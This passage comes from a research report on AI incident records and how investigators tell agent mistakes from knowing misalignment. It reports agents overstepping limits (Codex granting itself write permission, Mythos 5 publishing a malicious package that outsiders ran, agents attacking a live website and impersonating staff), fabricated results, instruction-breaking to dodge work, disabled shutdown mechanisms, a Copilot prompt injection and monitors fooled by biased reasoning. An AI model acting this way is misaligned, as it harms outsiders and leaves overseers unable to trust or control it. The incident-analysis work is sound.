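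An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood the instruction or lost track of it during a long task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred". They expect it to become clearer, because incompetence is a less plausible explanation when a model is more competent. That is true for simple instructions, but people also give more competent models longer and vaguer tasks, which are easier to misunderstand.

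Imitation is harder to rule out. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of liars, confessions and machines that turn on their makers. In one of the Centre's cases, a coding agent invented results to make a bug look fixed, and said it did so "so you'd stop being angry". A person might say this to an angry customer, and a model could produce the same sentence whatever the real cause of the invented results. Several of the study's published examples include similar admissions, which deserve as little trust as the Replit agent's confession.

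Defenders of the registers can reply that the labels describe conduct. If an agent tells its user that the tests passed when they didn't, the user is misled and will make the same bad decision whether the agent schemed, made a mistake or imitated a fictional character. METR's tiers fit this reply well, because the oversight needed to catch an act doesn't depend on what went on inside the agent. Someone investigating a company's safeguards can use the scores without settling whether the agent acted intentionally.

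The reply isn't enough for someone who wants to prevent the next incident. An agent that misread its instructions needs clearer instructions or fewer permissions, but clearer instructions won't help much with an agent that understood them and went ahead anyway. "Knowingly" therefore has to distinguish the two cases, and the best available evidence for doing so is reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted. In another of the Centre's cases, OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted in its reasoning that it had permission only to read files, and then gave itself permission to write one. This is strong evidence that it knew the limit. Even so, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise extra caution where such reasoning is the main evidence.

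One of Anthropic's incidents shows how difficult the judgement can be even with good records. IST reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had reached real systems. The models had been told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a malicious software package as part of a hacking exercise. It reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be an actual attack and "not okay", but then concluded that the environment was staged and published the package. Fifteen computers belonging to outsiders ran it.

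Whether the model knowingly overreached depends on why it concluded that the systems weren't real. It may have believed what people had told it, in which case the fault lies mostly with whoever left the connection open. Or it may have chosen the explanation that let it finish the task, despite signs that the systems were real. The model's written reasoning is consistent with both explanations. Repeating the exercise with accurate instructions would help show which is right, since a model that had made an honest mistake should stop once it is told the internet is real.

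## What incident records need for alignment research

Anthropic later ran such an experiment, restarting Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and editing the evidence it saw, a method called resampling. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same tool outputs without the earlier steps were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

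In July, Anthropic said its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now thinks Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that Anthropic should not have relied solely on the model's stated beliefs. The two explanations call for different remedies, but both are consistent with the same list of attacked systems and the same harm. Anthropic could choose between them because it had complete transcripts and could rerun the model.

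Alignment researchers study why AI systems act against the intentions of the people who build and use them. They want to know what instructions a system had, what it did, why, and how often it does such things. News-based records usually answer only part of this:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What a news-based record usually has |
|---|---|---|
| What instructions did the system have? | The developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, and any text the system read in files or on web pages | The user's account, perhaps with a screenshot |
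| What did it do? | A time-stamped log of every command and its result | The outcome and one or two steps |
| Why? | Its written reasoning before each action, and reruns under changed conditions | The agent's later explanation, or an expert's guess |
| How often? | The number of comparable runs, and of failures among them | Nothing |

Ezell and colleagues give an example of what incident records can leave out. The AI Incident Database attributes a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". More information could show whether the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training had received bad instructions, a problem the developer could fix.

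### Tracing an agent's failure to its causes

Aviation investigators trace a pilot's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to decisions at the airline. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents, with three layers of causes:

| Layer | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors, which stay the same from one use to the next | Training data and feedback; learning methods; system prompt (the developer's standing instructions); scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its user and tools) | Training rewarded answers that users liked over correct ones |
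| Contextual factors, which depend on the situation | Task definition; tools; information | The request is vague, or the agent can reach more of the computer than it needs |
| Cognitive errors | Observation; understanding; decision-making; action execution | The agent overlooks a file, or misinterprets one it has read |

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come immediately before the incident. These errors are observable flaws in the agent's behavior, and calling them "cognitive" does not imply a human-like mind. Most incidents have causes in several layers, and each cause suggests a remedy. If hidden instructions on a web page cause an agent to leak data, the developer can filter them out, the user can block the site, and further training may teach the model to ignore such instructions.

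Investigators need three kinds of information to tell the causes apart: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools. Ezell and colleagues would put only some of this in the incident report, such as redacted logs, the exact model version and a description of each tool. Developers would keep the rest, including complete logs, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, and provide it to investigators on request.

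An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why logs matter. A crafted email could make Copilot leak data. Public accounts describe the attack in detail, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot mistook the email's hidden instruction for a request from its user, or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway.

The framework would classify both as cognitive errors. Its decision-making category includes misinterpreting what the user wants and prioritising the wrong goal, so an agent that understood a rule and broke it could be grouped with one that never understood it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, distinguishes these cases. It defines a bad action as *misalignment* if the system knew that it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and as a *mistake* if the system caused harm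 without realising. The framework would be more useful to alignment researchers if it had an extra field for this distinction.

### One deletion, three explanations

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the old drafts in a folder and keep the signed contracts. The agent deletes the contracts too. Here are three ways it could have happened:

| | Misread request | Injected instruction | Knowing disregard |
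|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The contracts still had "draft" in their file names | A document contained hidden text telling AI agents to empty the folder | Emptying the folder was quicker than sorting it |
| Reasoning before the deletion | Lists the contracts as drafts | Treats the hidden text as part of the task | Notes that the user wants the contracts, then deletes them |
| System factors | Perhaps none | Scaffolding did not filter the text | Training may have rewarded finishing at any cost |
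| Contextual factors | Misleading file names | Malicious document | Tedious task, broad permission to delete |
| Cognitive error | Understanding | Understanding or decision-making | Decision-making |
| Useful rerun | Rename the files | Remove the hidden text | Make the sorting easier |
| Likely remedy | Confirm before deleting | Filter documents | Restrict permissions, change the training |

A harm-based scheme would label all three cases as property damage, and a journalist who heard only from the user would write the same story about each.

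Reruns matter because agents do not always write down what drives their behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test of this kind on Kimi K2 Thinking. Researchers asked the model to add an automatic error check to a code library and save the change, but existing errors in the library blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions to get around the block. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests that it was avoiding work. When asked about the situation in the third person, it also never said that the errors should stay.

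The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose to show less after cheating than after doing the job properly. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they accept that the model might have found the test confusing or recognised it as one.

The post collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths. Anthropic's revision replaced an innocent explanation with a more worrying one. A first impression, whether alarming or innocent, is therefore not a safe basis for a permanent label.

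To rerun an incident, researchers need at least a transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even these may not be enough if the agent used a live website that has since changed.

### From an incident to a new test

Anthropic's investigation of four incidents is a documented case of incident data changing how a company tests its models. All four occurred in hacking exercises. Before them, Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that both contained conflicting evidence about whether the systems were real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since added such a test to its pre-release checks.

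In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates are a better guide than an incident count to whether the models have improved, because all three faced the same situation. The rates may not carry over to the real internet, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

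Anthropic also found from the transcripts that new monitors designed to read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. Any register that uses a language model to grade transcripts could miss incidents for the same reason.

The evidence of a change in training is weaker. Anthropic searched its training data and past models without finding a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, but it didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced it on a separate test. Anthropic thinks these exercises may explain some of the newer models' improvement, but this doesn't show that the incidents caused the improvement.

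METR wants outside investigators to have more ways to look for root causes. According to The Decoder, these include searching training data for similar incidents, interviewing staff and running the models themselves. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

### What the Agent Incident Registry adds

Most researchers cannot access transcripts like these. Kumar and colleagues try to get more out of public sources by recording how each failure happened. For the Agent Incident Registry, they gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record needs a source they could retrieve and a supporting word-for-word quotation.

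The main fields are:

| Field | Options, with the number of records where published |
|---|---|
| Causal role | The agent acted (380); the AI system was the target (69); a person acted on its output (36); researchers only drew out a response (2) |
| How the event became public | Attack or attempted attack in real use (110); failure without an attacker (92); responsible disclosure of a vulnerability (199); research demonstration (86) |
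| Realised harm | Yes (184) or no |
| Autonomy | Assistant; copilot that needs approval; semi-autonomous; fully autonomous |
| System involved | Twelve types, such as coding agents and browser agents |
| Trigger | Eight families, such as an injected instruction or an action with no attacker |
| Safeguards | Eleven types, or "none/unknown" |

Kumar and colleagues also map the records to ten security risks for AI agents listed by OWASP, a software-security organisation. They assign at least one risk to 451 records, many of which have several, and mark the remaining 36 as outside the list's scope.

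In the contracts example, the injected instruction would be "Agent Goal Hijack". The misread request fits "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", which covers unsafe use of a tool within the agent's permissions. Knowing disregard fits "Rogue Agents", which covers harmful behaviour outside an agent's authorised scope. But neither of these last two definitions depends on what the agent knew, so two coders could easily swap the labels. The mapping is therefore poor at separating mistakes from misalignment, although it identifies attacks well.

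The registry has no agreement score, but Kumar and colleagues flag 113 records in which the agent's causal role is debatable. Harm occurred in 33% of the records in which they judge that the agent acted, and this figure ranges from 27% to 42% depending on how one settles the debatable cases.

Missing information is a bigger problem than disagreement. The sources don't show how safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 records, and the agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487. Better fields wouldn't fill these gaps, because nobody published the facts.

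The registry is also unsuitable for estimating risk. Harm occurred in 54% of the records in which a fully autonomous generative system acted, compared with 8% for assistants. This difference is not strong evidence that autonomy increases risk, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm whatever the system. A single research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of those 75 involved realised harm.

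The registry is much better for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an agent encounters a malicious instruction. The benchmark covers three of the registry's twelve types of system, and every case has an attacker. The registry holds 92 failures without an attacker, and 87 of those caused actual harm. A perfect score on InjecAgent is therefore no evidence that an agent won't delete the wrong files when nobody is attacking it. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, but anyone can check this finding against the benchmark.

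### A template for reports in stages

Companies could supply the missing facts if a form had fields for them. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that links an initial report, follow-ups and a final report under one number. This would suit cases like Anthropic's, where the first explanation was wrong.

The template handles uncertainty better than the OECD's form. Reporters mark dates, the number of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. They are asked to describe what the system did in one box, without causal explanations, and to give suspected causes in another. They must also give the model's name and version. Optional questions cover the system's autonomy, its connections to other tools and its safeguards.

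A completed template would still not explain the deleted contracts, because it has no field for prompts, logs or the agent's reasoning. A reporter would probably tick "model issue" whether the agent misread a request or knowingly disregarded it. Harm type is mandatory but has no "none" option, which makes near misses awkward to record. Adding fields for the exact wording of the instruction at issue and the location of the preserved logs would fix the worst of these problems without making the form much longer. Sidhu and colleagues present the template as a starting point and have not reported a trial of it.

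### GovAI's recommendations as choices about data

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to policymakers, each of which would affect what evidence exists after the next incident. AI incidents support some of them, while others rest mostly on experience in other industries. The assessment of that support in the last column is not GovAI's.

| Recommendation | What it would add | Support |
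|---|---|---|
| Include near misses | Failures that stopped short of harm | Mostly analogy |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Incidents before release | Strong, from AI incidents |
| Require independent investigations | A check on the company's data and explanation | Good, from a few AI cases |
| Improve agent attribution | A link from an attack to the agent behind it | Clear need, untested methods |
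| Specify what data to preserve | Evidence for reruns | Strong, from AI incidents |
| Pilot safe harbours | Earlier and franker reports | Mostly analogy |
| Follow up on fixes | Evidence of whether the remedy worked | Some, from repeated tests |

The case for covering tests is simple, since the Hugging Face breach and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in them.

The case for outside investigators is almost as strong. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Its staff found those runs in August while assembling material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, it planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice, first with questions about how OpenAI had put the data together and then because the transcripts were incomplete (METR, 2026). Redwood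 Research, its partner in the investigation, reports that OpenAI eventually shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

Staff found Anthropic's fourth incident about seven months after it happened, which is also an argument for keeping data. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' conversations for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Under a 30-day limit, nobody could have investigated an incident found after seven months.

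With better attribution, Hugging Face would have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it. GovAI's summary doesn't specify a method of attribution. An identifying tag would work for companies that cooperate, but someone running an open model could remove it.

Supporters of near-miss reporting mostly point to other industries. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim draw lessons from nine case studies of safety-critical industries. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* argues that frontier AI is a "security-critical" sector, like aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research. These comparisons are a good reason to try near-miss reporting, but they don't show how well it would work for software that changes every few months and has millions of users. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA's voluntary reporting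 system for aviation cannot be used to estimate how often events happen, so near-miss reports are more likely to help explain why events happen than to measure their frequency.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they attempted a common database attack and impersonated staff. The firm redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one. Nobody was harmed and no regulator required a report, but both organisations published one. Researchers need details like the instruction never to give up to explain the agents' behaviour.

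This case is also weak evidence that safe harbours are unnecessary, since both organisations were candid without one. But Neely concedes that both had reputational reasons to be open, and a large company facing lawsuits may behave differently. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If agencies agree, researchers could compare reports from before and after the change, which would be better evidence than an analogy.

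Anthropic's repeated test is an example of what follow-up could look like. It found that the newer models still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, which a regulator would not have learned from a promise alone to fix the problem.

### What richer records cost

In the contracts example, a complete log might contain the contracts themselves and the names of people who never used the agent. Developers can remove names, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. Keeping less data protects privacy but makes events harder to reconstruct. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a limited period, and longer if someone reports an incident or the agent does risky work such as handling money. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, so an incident involving them may leave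 no log.

Trade secrets cause a similar conflict, because investigators may need scaffolding code, training details or access to the model's internal workings, which companies don't want competitors to see. Letting investigators work on the company's premises protects the secrets, but the public then has to trust investigators whose evidence it can't check. Ezell and colleagues add that regulators with access may lack the technical expertise to analyse what they see.

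Detailed records also add to companies' legal risk because, as Ezell and colleagues note, the law on incident data is unclear. Publishing an accurate description of how an attack worked may help someone repeat it.

The biggest difficulty may be the amount of work involved. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a large number of false alarms would make detailed investigation infeasible, because each case takes so much work.

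METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents runs for an initial eight weeks, an average of two weeks per incident. At that pace, one team would need almost 27 years to investigate the 698 incidents that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found in five months of posts on X.
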